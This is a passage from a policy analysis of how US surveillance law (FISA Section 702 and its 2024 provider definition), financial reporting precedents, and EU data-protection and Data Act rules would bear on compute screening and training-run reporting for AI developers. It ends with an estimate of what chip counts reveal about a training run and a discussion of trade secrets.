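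On 9 November, eight days before the immigration proposal, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve moved in the opposite direction by withdrawing a 2020 plan to lower the record-keeping threshold for cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250. FinCEN also dropped a matching plan for the information that institutions pass to each other. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reported that the agencies had received nearly 3,000 comments, many based on form letters. Some commenters feared that the lower threshold would burden small institutions and make it harder to send money to relatives abroad. The agencies attributed the withdrawal to the time that had passed and to changes in cryptocurrency markets and the law.

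In October FinCEN (2026) withdrew two other proposals, one on transfers to privately held cryptocurrency wallets and one on services that mix users' funds to hide their origin, citing the administration's deregulatory agenda. The government has also cut back a register of company owners that Congress created in 2021. FinCEN exempted domestic companies and US persons from reporting ownership in March 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)*. A final version of the exemption took effect in August 2026.

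Bank screening has not grown steadily, but the record supports a narrower fear that an administration can quickly attach a new purpose to information companies already collect. The abandoned transfer plan would have made institutions create more records at their own expense, which gave them a reason to resist. The immigration proposal mostly adds a new use and some questions to an ownership file that banks already keep. A cloud identity program would create a similar file on Kadaka's founders.

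Reporting can also expand without any new decision. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports has not changed since it was set more than fifty years ago, when $10,000 was worth roughly $80,000 in today's money. Banks filed about 21.5 million of these reports in 2025, according to the House Financial Services Committee (2026), which wants higher thresholds. The committee cited a 2024 finding by Congress's audit office that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4 percent of cash reports. A fixed compute threshold would have a similar effect. Training runs that only a few companies can afford today would become routine, and providers would have to report them unless someone raised the limit.

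## Foreign-intelligence surveillance and data centers

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies obtain the communications of foreigners living abroad, such as Kadaka's founders, from American companies without a separate court order for each target. In April 2024 Congress expanded the range of companies that must help, reportedly to include data centers. Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 and Congress is divided over renewing it, but collection continues under a court approval that runs until about 17 March 2027. Chip-rental companies may have to assist with this surveillance, and the identity files they keep from screening customers could help analysts choose targets.

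### How Section 702 works

The original 1978 act requires officials who want to monitor someone to show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that the person is a foreign power or its agent. Congress removed that step for foreigners abroad when it added Section 702 in 2008. Under Section 702, the court approves a program for up to a year and officials choose the individual targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

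Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court a certification describing the foreign intelligence they want. The court has approved four topics so far: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the drug trade. The officials also submit rules for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the collected data. The court checks these rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

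Analysts then pick targets. Each must be a non-US person whom they reasonably believe to be abroad and expect to possess, receive or communicate foreign intelligence. A target can be a company or an individual. Analysts collect its communications through "selectors", such as the email addresses and telephone numbers it uses, and must justify each selector in writing. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, stresses in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) that the law does not permit bulk collection.

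The government gets the data by serving a directive on an "electronic communication service provider". Georgetown Law quotes a directive that demanded "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection. A company can ask the court to cancel or change a directive. If the court orders the company to comply and it refuses, the court can hold it in contempt.

Americans' messages enter the system through their foreign contacts. If analysts target a foreign ministry official who corresponds with an engineer in Ohio, they also receive the engineer's messages to the official. The agencies call this incidental collection. Analysts can later search the stored data for the engineer's name without a warrant if they have specific reasons to expect the search to find foreign intelligence. Since 2024, FBI staff have also needed a written justification and approval from a supervisor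 or lawyer, and they generally may not search only for evidence of a crime.

### What the 2025 figures count

| ODNI figures | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| FBI searches for Americans' data | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Terms for searching Americans' data at three other agencies | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |

The number of targets rose by 20 percent in 2025. The count may overstate the number of people targeted, because ODNI counts each selector as a separate target until analysts learn that several belong to one user. But it leaves out people who only corresponded with a target.

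The FBI figure counts unique search terms, so a name that agents enter fifty times counts once. But it overcounts batch searches, because if one search in a batch of fifty concerns an American, the FBI counts all fifty. The FBI can search only the data it receives, which in 2025 came from about 3 percent of targets, or roughly 10,600.

The FBI's count omitted some searches because, as the Justice Department's inspector general found, the bureau did not track those produced by one of its filtering tools. The fall from 119,383 FBI searches in 2022 may therefore be smaller than it looks. According to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026), the surveillance court reportedly objected to such tools when it renewed the program in 2026, and the Trump administration planned to appeal. Glenn Gerstell, a former top lawyer at the National Security Agency (NSA),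 replied that most of the uncounted searches would probably have complied with the rules anyway, but acknowledged that there were no data to confirm this. In *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), the FBI put compliance at 98.9 percent among the searches it had identified and the Justice Department had reviewed.

### From a court defeat to a wider definition

The 2024 expansion began when a company objected to part of a directive. The company's name and services remain secret. In 2022, Judge Rudolph Contreras of the surveillance court ruled that the company was not an electronic communication service provider for the disputed services. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it neither supplied a communication service nor had access to communications.

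The Justice Department appealed and lost in 2023. The appeal judges held that the definition depends on the service a company is providing (emptywheel, *FISC Rules that Redacted Is Not Subject to FISA 702*, 2023). A company that runs an email service therefore has to help with surveillance of the email, but not automatically with surveillance of everything else it sells.

ODNI published redacted versions of both rulings in August 2023. Congress then changed the definition in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which became law on 20 April 2024. The act added "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. Under this wording, a company can qualify without offering a communication service or being able to read anyone's messages.

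Congress excluded entities that are primarily hotels or other public accommodations, homes, community facilities, or places that serve food. The exclusions address critics' warnings that the government could order coffee shops to assist with surveillance. They do not mention data centers or office landlords.

CyberScoop reported that the new wording was aimed at data centers, although the government has never formally confirmed this. The Justice Department under President Biden promised to use the wording only for the type of business that had prompted it. The Trump administration has made no such promise, according to Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, tried to clarify the wording, but his change never became law.

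In 2026, members of both parties proposed narrowing the definition again. The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which Senator Ron Wyden introduced with one Democrat and two Republicans, would repeal the 2024 wording and cancel any directive that depended on it. Another Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow the definition and require warrants for searches about Americans.

Representative Andy Biggs offered a more gradual change in an *Amendment to H.R. 8035* (2026). It would have ended the wider definition on 31 December 2026. Companies covered only by that definition could have received a directive only if they provided the type of service at issue in the two rulings, which would have made the Biden-era promise legally binding. The government would also have had to send the court each new directive issued to such a company within seven days. None of these proposals has become law.

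This history supports a fear common in the letters on cloud screening, that a government will widen a rule after adopting it. Within a year of the courts reading the definition narrowly, the government obtained broader wording and offered only a promise about how it would use the new wording. Congress did vote on that change, whereas the 2024 cloud proposal would have let Commerce lower the threshold for AI reports without asking Congress or the public.

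### The lapse in June 2026 and the fight over renewal

The 2024 act extended Section 702 for only two years. Short extensions kept it in force after April 2026 while Congress debated renewal. On 5 June, seven Republicans joined Democrats to block a renewal in the Senate (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On 11 June, the House failed to pass a short extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and the section's automatic repeal took effect the next day. As of early December, that House vote appears to be the latest on renewal.

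Collection has continued since the repeal because court orders and directives issued before it remain valid until they expire. The court reportedly approved the current certification in March 2026. The government has not published the order, but the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, calculates that the order expires on 17 March 2027. Until then, companies with existing directives must still comply, and they remain protected from lawsuits. It is less clear whether the government can serve a directive on a company that did not have one before the repeal.

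If Congress does nothing, officials will generally need a court order for each target. In 2025 they had about 606 targets under FISA's individual-order powers, compared with 349,823 under Section 702. Most current surveillance could not continue under that requirement. Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley have asked the administration to look for other methods and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap.

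Supporters want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress takes office in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan by Republican Senator Mike Rounds to attach the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act quickly, because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702".

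Opponents want to wait for the same reason. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). On 12 November, Demand Progress announced a letter in which it and 26 other groups opposed using the defense bill (*Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026).

The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director have urged Congress to restore Section 702, warning that delay endangers Americans at home and troops abroad. The government says that over 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. Both points appear in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary dated 4 December that treated the outcome as open.

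The main dispute is whether searches for Americans' data should require a warrant. A warrant rule would not protect Kadaka's founders, since it would apply only to searches about Americans. The definition of a provider matters more to cloud companies. The 2024 wording of that definition returns if Congress renews the section unchanged, as H.R. 8035 would. If Congress does not renew the section, the wording loses its effect when the remaining directives expire.

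### Whether a chip-rental company could receive a directive

No public ruling or document confirms that a company renting out AI chips has received a Section 702 directive. The answers in the table are inferences from the wording of the law and assume that Section 702 is in force.

| Type of company | Before April 2024 | Under the 2024 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Public cloud that rents out chips | Probably covered | Probably covered |
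| Operator that runs a data center for one developer | Doubtful | Probably covered |
| Colocation center that houses customers' own machines | Doubtful | Probably covered if it has access to the machines or cables |
| Foreign company with data centers only abroad | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

The older definition already included remote computing services, such as renting chips to the public. So Kadaka's US provider could probably have received a directive before 2024, even for a service without messaging.

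Congress's 2024 change made a bigger difference for colocation centers and private leases. Those operators may fall outside the Stored Communications Act because they do not offer computing to the public, but the 2024 wording does not require an operator to serve the public. An operator might therefore have no duty under that act to withhold customer records from officials, yet have to assist with surveillance under Section 702.

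A colocation center usually cannot read its customers' files, but it controls the building. A directive could, in principle, require it to give officials access to a room, a cable or a machine. The operator would help in secret, so the customer might not find out. This is the main reason the change matters for large AI developers that use colocation.

The government would reply that every target must still be a foreigner abroad with a link to foreign intelligence, whichever company assists. This is a fair answer to the claim that the change lets agencies monitor whole data centers. But customers still lose some control, because they can no longer assume that only a company with access to their data could be ordered to help.

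Section 702 mostly does not apply to foreign data centers, the subject of the November 2026 chip rule, because it authorizes surveillance carried out inside the United States with the help of companies there. It would be hard to use a directive to compel a Polish company with no American business to help, though US agencies can spy abroad under other powers.

### Whether a training run counts as a communication

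The 2024 definition refers to equipment that may carry or store communications. Servers and network switches in an AI data center seem to fit that description even if a customer uses them only for training, because the same machines could store email. US wiretap law also defines electronic communications broadly enough to include most transfers of data over a network, so Kadaka is probably sending a communication in the legal sense when it uploads its training data.

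Section 702 lets officials acquire "foreign intelligence information", which can include more than messages. Apple's transparency report lists photos and device backups among the data that a FISA order can require, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Code, training data and model weights on a provider's disks are also stored files, so officials could probably collect them if their owner were a valid target.

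The calculations inside a chip are harder to describe as communications, and the provider's billing records are harder still. A directive compels a provider to help collect a target's data. Using a directive only to learn how many chips a customer rented would stretch that purpose, although officials might need some account details to find the right machine.

For most AI developers, the requirement of a foreign-intelligence purpose limits surveillance more than the meaning of "communication" does. FISA defines foreign intelligence to include information about a foreign power or territory that relates to US national defense, security or foreign affairs. Information about a Shanghai laboratory training a model for the Chinese military would easily meet that definition. Information about Kadaka, which is training an ordinary language model in Estonia, would not, unless analysts had reason to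 connect Kadaka to something that did. A provider's knowledge of the size of Kadaka's training run would not by itself give them that reason.

The FBI credits Section 702 with contributing to 89 percent of its technical reporting on emerging technology and 95 percent on cyber threats. The FBI did not define "emerging technology" or mention AI training, so these figures do not show that it has monitored AI developers.

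### Whether customer files make targeting easier

A verified customer file would probably help analysts, because it contains much of what they need to choose a surveillance target. If someone attacked an American power company from a rented server, a provider that didn't screen customers might have only an email address and a stolen card number. The file required by the 2024 proposal could suggest new selectors and show whether the customer is a foreigner abroad. Analysts would still have to establish a foreign-intelligence purpose.

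The same records could also keep analysts from targeting Americans by mistake. If an American reporter in Istanbul had proved her citizenship to her provider, an analyst who saw the file would know that Section 702 bars targeting her. If the provider deleted her documents after the check, as CDT wanted, the file would protect her only if it still included a note that she was a US person.

However, an analyst could not rely on Commerce's categories to tell who is a US person under FISA. The 2024 proposal would have covered the account of a Denver startup with a large French shareholder, even though the startup is a US person under FISA. The proposal would also have counted a French student in Chicago as a US person, which the student is not under FISA.

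If a screening rule left the files with providers, officials would have to demand them before an analyst could see them, but if it required reports to Commerce, the government would already have a list of foreign AI developers. The January 2026 rule on chips for China produces such a list, naming the intended remote users. Analysts could not use Section 702 to compel a Chinese data center to cooperate, but they could look for those users' accounts at American email companies. There is no public evidence that Commerce has shared such lists for this purpose.

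The government would answer that screening gives the agencies no new surveillance power. Justice Department lawyers review the NSA's targeting decisions, and the agencies must report violations to the court, including the improper targeting of foreigners. A 2022 executive order requires privacy safeguards for people of every nationality, which also matters for data transfers from Europe. These controls make an analyst less likely to target Kadaka just out of curiosity about its model.

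The reply is weaker on practical grounds. Section 702 does not require a judge to approve each foreign target, so the effort of identifying people limits surveillance. Customer files would reduce that effort for every foreign account that interested an analyst. The November 2026 rule adds much less to the problem, because a company's headquarters location and parent's name seldom reveal which email address an engineer uses.

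## European data-protection law

A cloud provider may break European law by obeying a US reporting rule. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, binds companies established in the EU, including the European subsidiaries of American providers. It generally lets them identify their customers, but leaves little room for sending a foreign government routine reports on named people. A newer law, the EU Data Act, gives some protection to data about companies.

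In a hypothetical case, an AI laboratory in Berlin, a limited company with two founders, rents chips in Frankfurt for a large training run. Its contract is with the German subsidiary of a US provider. In this scenario, the United States has adopted the 2024 proposal after all, and the provider must keep files on the laboratory's owners and report the run to the US Commerce Department.

### Which records are personal data

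The GDPR protects information about identifiable individuals, so it does not cover a laboratory's name, registered address or company bank account, or the number of chips the laboratory rents. It does cover the founders' names, home addresses and passport details. It also covers the details of the engineer who manages the laboratory's cloud account, because the European Court of Justice ruled in April 2025 that the name and contact details of a person acting for a company are still personal data. Entries in the connection log are personal data if the provider can link them to a particular engineer.

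European data-protection law protects a sole trader more than a company. If a freelance developer in Leipzig rents eight chips in her own name, her payments and even her hours of chip use are personal data.

Drafters of a US rule could therefore reduce the conflict fairly easily. A report with only the laboratory's name and the size and dates of its run would contain no personal data. Reports under the 2024 proposal, however, would also have included the identity and connection records.

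### What the provider may collect and keep

Article 5 of the GDPR lets a provider collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and keep it only as long as that purpose requires. CDT argued in 2024 that keeping foreigners' details for two years conflicted with these limits, because the GDPR often requires companies to delete personal data they are not using.

Keeping records for two years is not in itself excessive. German tax law makes businesses keep invoices for eight years, and European banks generally keep identity records for five years after a customer leaves. CDT's argument is stronger for records that serve no purpose in Europe. The subsidiary needs a name and address for its bills, but it has little use for a founder's home address or an old log entry showing when an engineer signed in.

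Every use of personal data needs one of the legal bases listed in Article 6 of the GDPR. A German bank that checks passports relies on its legal obligation to do so. But under Article 6(3), the obligation must come from EU or member-state law, so a US Commerce Department rule does not qualify, even if it clearly binds a cloud provider's American parent company.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, considered the alternatives in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025). It thought consent was usually inappropriate when an authority is exercising its powers. In the Berlin case, each founder and engineer would also have to consent individually, since the company cannot consent for them. The EDPB ruled out the argument that disclosure is necessary to perform a contract.

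The remaining legal basis is the provider's legitimate interests, which might include avoiding American penalties. The EDPB accepts this basis for disclosures to foreign authorities only in exceptional circumstances, after weighing the individual's rights. In an earlier opinion on the CLOUD Act, it concluded that those rights would outweigh a company's interest in avoiding penalties for refusing a foreign police request.

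The EDPB also ruled out a practice very similar to the 2024 identity program. Citing a 2023 judgment against Meta, it stated that a private company cannot rely on legitimate interests to store personal data in case the police later request it, if storing the data is unrelated to the company's own business. The Berlin provider may check a founder's passport to guard against an unpaid bill for 4,000 chips, but it probably may not keep the founder's details for two more years only because the FBI might want them.

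The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the authorities that wrote them can impose fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending European Facebook users' data to the United States.

### Foreign orders and the exceptions for transfers

Under Article 48, an order from a foreign court or authority has no force in the EU unless it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance between prosecutors. If Commerce wrote directly to the German subsidiary, the subsidiary would have no duty under European law to answer. In a criminal case, the EDPB would generally expect the subsidiary to refer the US authorities to the German authorities under the treaty. That procedure is not available for a report on an ordinary training run, because nobody suspects the laboratory of a crime.

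Commerce would more likely put the duty on the American parent, which would then ask its subsidiary for the data. According to the EDPB, Article 48 of the GDPR does not apply to that request, but sending the data to the parent is still a transfer out of the EU. The subsidiary needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and a ground for transfer under Chapter V.

A standing rule may also fall outside Article 48 because the article refers to judgments and decisions, and a regulation that covers every provider in advance is arguably neither. This would not help the provider much, since Article 48 is not itself a ground for transfer and the other requirements would still apply.

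When nothing else permits a transfer, Article 49 offers exceptions for specific situations. One covers important reasons of public interest, but EU or member-state law must recognize that interest, so a US national-security interest is not enough by itself. Another covers transfers needed for legal claims. The EDPB reads these exceptions narrowly and associates them mainly with occasional transfers. They might allow the subsidiary to send one founder's details for a particular American case, but they are poorly suited to a rule that requires a report every time a foreign customer starts a large run.

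### From Schrems II to the Data Privacy Framework

A provider does not need Article 49 if the European Commission has adopted an adequacy decision, a finding that another country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. The Commission has adopted three for the United States. The Court of Justice annulled the first in 2015 and the second in 2020, both after complaints by the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) attributes both annulments to US surveillance practices that did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress.

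In the 2020 judgment, *Schrems II*, the court found that Section 702 did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary. It also found that Europeans had no independent body that could hear their complaints and bind the intelligence agencies. The court still allowed companies to transfer data under standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to protect the data, but the exporter must check whether the destination country's law lets the recipient keep that promise.

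The third decision, from July 2023, supports the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. President Biden's 2022 executive order had limited signals intelligence to what was necessary and proportionate. It also led to a Data Protection Review Court within the Justice Department, which can make binding decisions on Europeans' complaints. American companies join the framework by publicly committing to its privacy principles, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. More than 3,700 organizations were taking part in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

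If the US provider has joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, its German subsidiary has a ground for sending the founders' data to the parent. The framework also lets members depart from its principles where American law requires it. But the subsidiary still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, and it does not seem to have one for sending the data only so that the parent can report to the US Department of Commerce.

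The position is less clear if the parent already holds the records for an ordinary reason such as global billing, because it could then report them from the United States without a new transfer. The founders are therefore better protected if the provider keeps its account records in Europe.

A reporting rule would create a duty to report foreign cloud customers whom no one suspects, which the Commission did not examine in its 2023 assessment. The Commission considered access through subpoenas, court orders and warrants, as well as foreign-intelligence surveillance. The review court hears only complaints about signals intelligence, so a Berlin founder could not use it to contest a report to Commerce. Commerce would also have an awkward dual role, because it administers the framework for the US government and would receive the reports.

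### The Latombe case

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 decision. He sits on the board of the French data-protection authority but sued in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). The court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025.

Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October on four grounds, listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025). He disputes the finding that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges make them independent enough. He also argues that a tribunal needs a basis in law, whereas the General Court examined the safeguards themselves and did not require a statute.

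The other two grounds concern bulk collection, in which agencies gather data in transit without choosing individual targets. The General Court held that a judge need not approve bulk collection beforehand if judicial review is available afterwards. It also found no violation in the president's power to secretly add to the purposes for which bulk collection is permitted.

Microsoft has intervened to defend the framework. It explained in *Protecting privacy as a fundamental right while supporting transatlantic data flows* (2026) that many of its customers depend on moving data across the Atlantic. The Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

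The General Court's decision offers limited reassurance because the judges assessed the framework on the facts of 2023 and did not have to decide whether later changes in Washington had undermined it.

### Weaker American oversight

The first of those changes came in January 2025, when President Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an agency that reviews US surveillance programs, leaving it without a quorum. Travis LeBlanc, one of the dismissed members, told Just Security that European confidence in the framework had relied substantially on the board's independent reports. A judge found the removals unlawful in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling. The appeals court later put the case on hold to await a Supreme Court decision about the FTC, according to *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight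 Board* by Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (2025).

That decision, *Trump v. Slaughter*, held on 29 June 2026 that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. Schrems's organization, noyb, responded the same day in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. The group counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's adequacy decision and called on the Commission to withdraw that decision. The EDPB's chair was more cautious in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (Talus, 2026), reminding the Commission that an independent supervisory authority is a key element of adequacy and asking it to assess the ruling's effect.

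Officials on both sides played down the problem at a conference in November. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the Commerce Department, said that FTC commissioners remained able and obliged to enforce companies' promises, and that complaints go through the company, an independent dispute body and arbitration before they reach the FTC. This is a reasonable argument about how often the FTC would be needed, but it does not answer the legal objection, because the GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether the foreign supervisor is independent.

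Christakis, Propp and Swire distinguish the FTC from the review court in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*. They point out that the Supreme Court ruled on limits that Congress places on the president, whereas a Justice Department regulation protects the review court's judges. Under older precedents, the executive must obey its own regulations until it repeals them. Noyb considers this protection worthless because a president can change the executive order at any time.

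Christakis and colleagues are probably right that the ruling leaves the review court intact, but the court's independence still depends on an administration being willing not to change the rules. Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) notes that the dismissed oversight officials accuse the president of violating the same executive order that is meant to bind him. The article also suggests that he could restore the FTC's independence by executive order, at least for European data, but considers this unlikely.

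The lapse in June 2026 of Section 702, a main reason for *Schrems II*, could help or harm the framework. From March 2027 officials will generally need individual court orders, which they could rarely get for founders of AI companies, so American law would come closer to European standards on this point. But if the president filled the gap with an executive order, surveillance under it might not need a judge's approval. If Congress instead renewed the old law unchanged, it would bring back the wider definition of a provider, which the Commission did not assess in 2023.

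The Commission must decide in 2027 whether its finding is still justified, according to CEPA's *US Supreme Court Jeopardizes Transatlantic Data Deal*. Schrems's lawyers were drafting a new complaint in August 2026 but had not filed it by mid-November. As of early December, transfers under the framework remain lawful.

If the framework were struck down because of the FTC, the Berlin provider could probably switch to standard contractual clauses, which never depended on that agency. A judgment against US government access would be far more serious, because it would undermine the clauses as well. Even under the clauses, the subsidiary and its parent would have to assess whether American disclosure rules go beyond what is necessary in a democratic society. A duty to report customers who are not suspected of wrongdoing would make that assessment hard to pass.

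### Company data and the EU Data Act

The GDPR does not protect the laboratory's own secrets, such as the size and timing of its run. The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, partly fills this gap by covering non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the Union.

Article 28 requires providers to publish which country's jurisdiction their infrastructure is subject to and to describe in general terms how they prevent foreign governments from getting data in breach of European law. The laboratory can compare these statements before it chooses a provider.

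Under Article 32, providers must take adequate technical, legal and organizational measures to prevent such access. If a foreign order has no international agreement behind it and would conflict with EU or national law, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to give reasons, be proportionate and be specific, for example by connecting the data to particular suspects. A foreign court must also be able to review the provider's objections and take account of interests that European law protects. Even then, the provider may hand over only the minimum amount of data, and it must tell the customer first unless secrecy is necessary for law enforcement.

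A court order for one suspect's usage records might satisfy these conditions, but a standing duty to report every large training run would not, since it requires no suspicion of anyone. However, Article 32 applies only where disclosure conflicts with another European or national rule, which weakens the laboratory's position. The most likely conflict is with rules protecting confidentiality, so the laboratory would need to show that its training plans deserve legal protection and that it had kept them secret.

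Providers admit they cannot promise to defeat American orders. On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without French approval. He said he could not, but that it had never happened and that Microsoft contests requests it considers unfounded. AWS's statement that it has not handed over business content stored abroad likewise describes its record so far, and is weak evidence of what a US court could compel.

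Analysts at theCUBE Research reached a similar conclusion after grading seven large cloud providers on how much control they leave to customers. *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, 2026) reported that none had an answer to the CLOUD Act. Amit Eyal Govrin, who led the work, noted that a failure in AWS's Frankfurt region might alert an engineer in Seattle or Hyderabad. AWS also runs a separate region in Brandenburg staffed by EU citizens. That reduces foreign employees' everyday access, but the parent company remains subject to American law.

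### How banks handle the same conflict

Bank screening shows that identity checks can comply with the GDPR. An American bank's Frankfurt branch identifies its customers and their beneficial owners under German and EU anti-money-laundering law. The branch has a European legal basis for holding these records and can keep them in Germany. European law still limits who may see the owners' details. In November 2022 the Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened registers of company owners to the general public, because the rule went further than necessary.

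Sanctions checks also cause less conflict than AI reports would. A bank compares a customer's name with a list, usually keeps the result, and tells the authorities only about a match or a blocked payment. Where the list is American and has no European counterpart, the bank has to rely on its legitimate interests to justify the check. This is easier to argue because the check intrudes little on anyone who isn't on the list.

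Sending data about many people to the US government has been much harder. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get records of international payments from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. Newspapers revealed the program in June 2006, and European data-protection authorities concluded that SWIFT had broken EU law. An EU-US agreement has governed the transfers since August 2010. It requires Europol, the EU police agency, to check whether each US request is as narrow as possible, and it allows US analysts to search the data only for people with a suspected link to terrorism.

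The closest parallel to the AI reports is the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, a 2010 American law that makes foreign banks report accounts held by US taxpayers. German banks could not lawfully have sent these reports to the US government based on American law alone, so Germany and the United States signed an agreement in 2013. German banks now report to their own tax authority, which passes the data to the United States.

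Disputes can continue even after an agreement, as in Belgium, where the data-protection authority ruled against similar tax transfers in 2023 and again in 2025, after a court annulled the first decision. But data has kept moving under these arrangements for more than a decade. The conflict over compute reports is therefore real under present law, though governments could largely resolve it if they wanted to. The stalled talks on an EU-US CLOUD Act agreement suggest that doing so would take years.

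### Which kinds of compute screening would be lawful

The table gives the likely position of the German subsidiary, assuming that the EU and Germany have adopted no screening rule of their own.

| What the provider does | Likely position under EU law |
|---|---|
| Checks the laboratory's registration, headquarters and parent company | Lawful, and mostly outside the GDPR |
| Checks a founder's passport to prevent fraud, then deletes the scan | Lawful if the risk justifies it |
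| Compares owners' names with a US restricted list and keeps the result in Europe | Probably lawful if it keeps no more than it needs |
| Keeps owners' details and connection logs for two years only because of a US rule | Probably unlawful |
| Gives the founders' details to US officials in one specific case | Sometimes lawful, after a case-by-case assessment |
| Routinely reports founders and engineers to Commerce | Probably unlawful without an agreement |
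| Routinely reports only the size and dates of a company's run | Allowed by the GDPR, but possibly barred by the Data Act |

The November 2026 chip rule fits fairly well within these limits. A European data center that asks where its customers and their parent companies are based handles mostly company data. Ownership checks that reach individual shareholders would need more care, especially because the Bureau of Industry and Security set no minimum shareholding. A certificate giving total use by companies from the listed countries would contain no personal data.

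The EU could also adopt its own identity rule, which would supply the legal basis that an American rule lacks. The Court of Justice accepted in 2020 that member states may require communications companies to keep records of all their users' civil identity and, to combat serious crime, to keep users' internet addresses for a limited period. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a German duty to identify buyers of SIM cards. An identity check limited to customers who rent thousands of chips would affect far fewer people than either measure. A law that required two years of connection logs for every small customer would be harder to defend.

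The EU already relies on developers to report large training runs. Under the AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The Berlin laboratory would report its own run, and its cloud provider would not have to send anyone information about the founders.

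## Training plans as trade secrets

A developer that reports its own training run, as the EU's AI Act requires, avoids most privacy problems but still has to reveal business plans. In US law, such plans are a trade secret if they are valuable because competitors do not know them and the developer takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. EU law uses a similar test, so Kadaka Labs could claim protection in Estonia too. The owner of a trade secret can sue people who steal or misuse it, but generally cannot refuse a government that has legal power to demand it. The objection to reporting is therefore mostly that the report might reach others. Officials might release it, spies might steal it from the government, or the cloud provider might use it to compete.

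### What a chip count and two dates reveal

Suppose Kadaka raises more money and rents 10,000 Nvidia H100s for sixty days. Large training runs never reach the chips' peak speed, which is about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for an H100. Meta reported using 38 to 43 percent of its chips' capacity to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, a model it released in 2024. At 40 percent, Kadaka's chips would perform

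10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 5.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

The research group Epoch AI estimates roughly the same amount for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Anyone who knew the number of chips and the dates could work out that Kadaka was probably attempting a model on that scale.

The chip count would reveal less about the model itself. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Kadaka's run would produce a model of about 410 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter, or about 130 billion with 200. The smaller model would be much cheaper to run for customers. The chip count is consistent with either model, and also with a series of smaller experiments.

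The training end date shows the earliest Kadaka could release the model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so the end date only narrows the release to a window of several months. A competitor could still use the date to bring forward its own launch or sign up customers before Kadaka could sell the model.

A competitor would learn more from other details. The architecture, meaning how the model's parts are arranged, would show which of the two models Kadaka was building. A list of data sources would show rivals what to buy or collect, and a description of training methods could spare them months of failed experiments. Details of security practices would be more useful to a thief than to a competitor, because a thief could learn where Kadaka stores its weights and who may copy them. Section 7.308 of the 2024 proposal called for information on training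 and security practices, so it threatened secrets more than a request for a chip count would.

### Quarterly reports from AI developers

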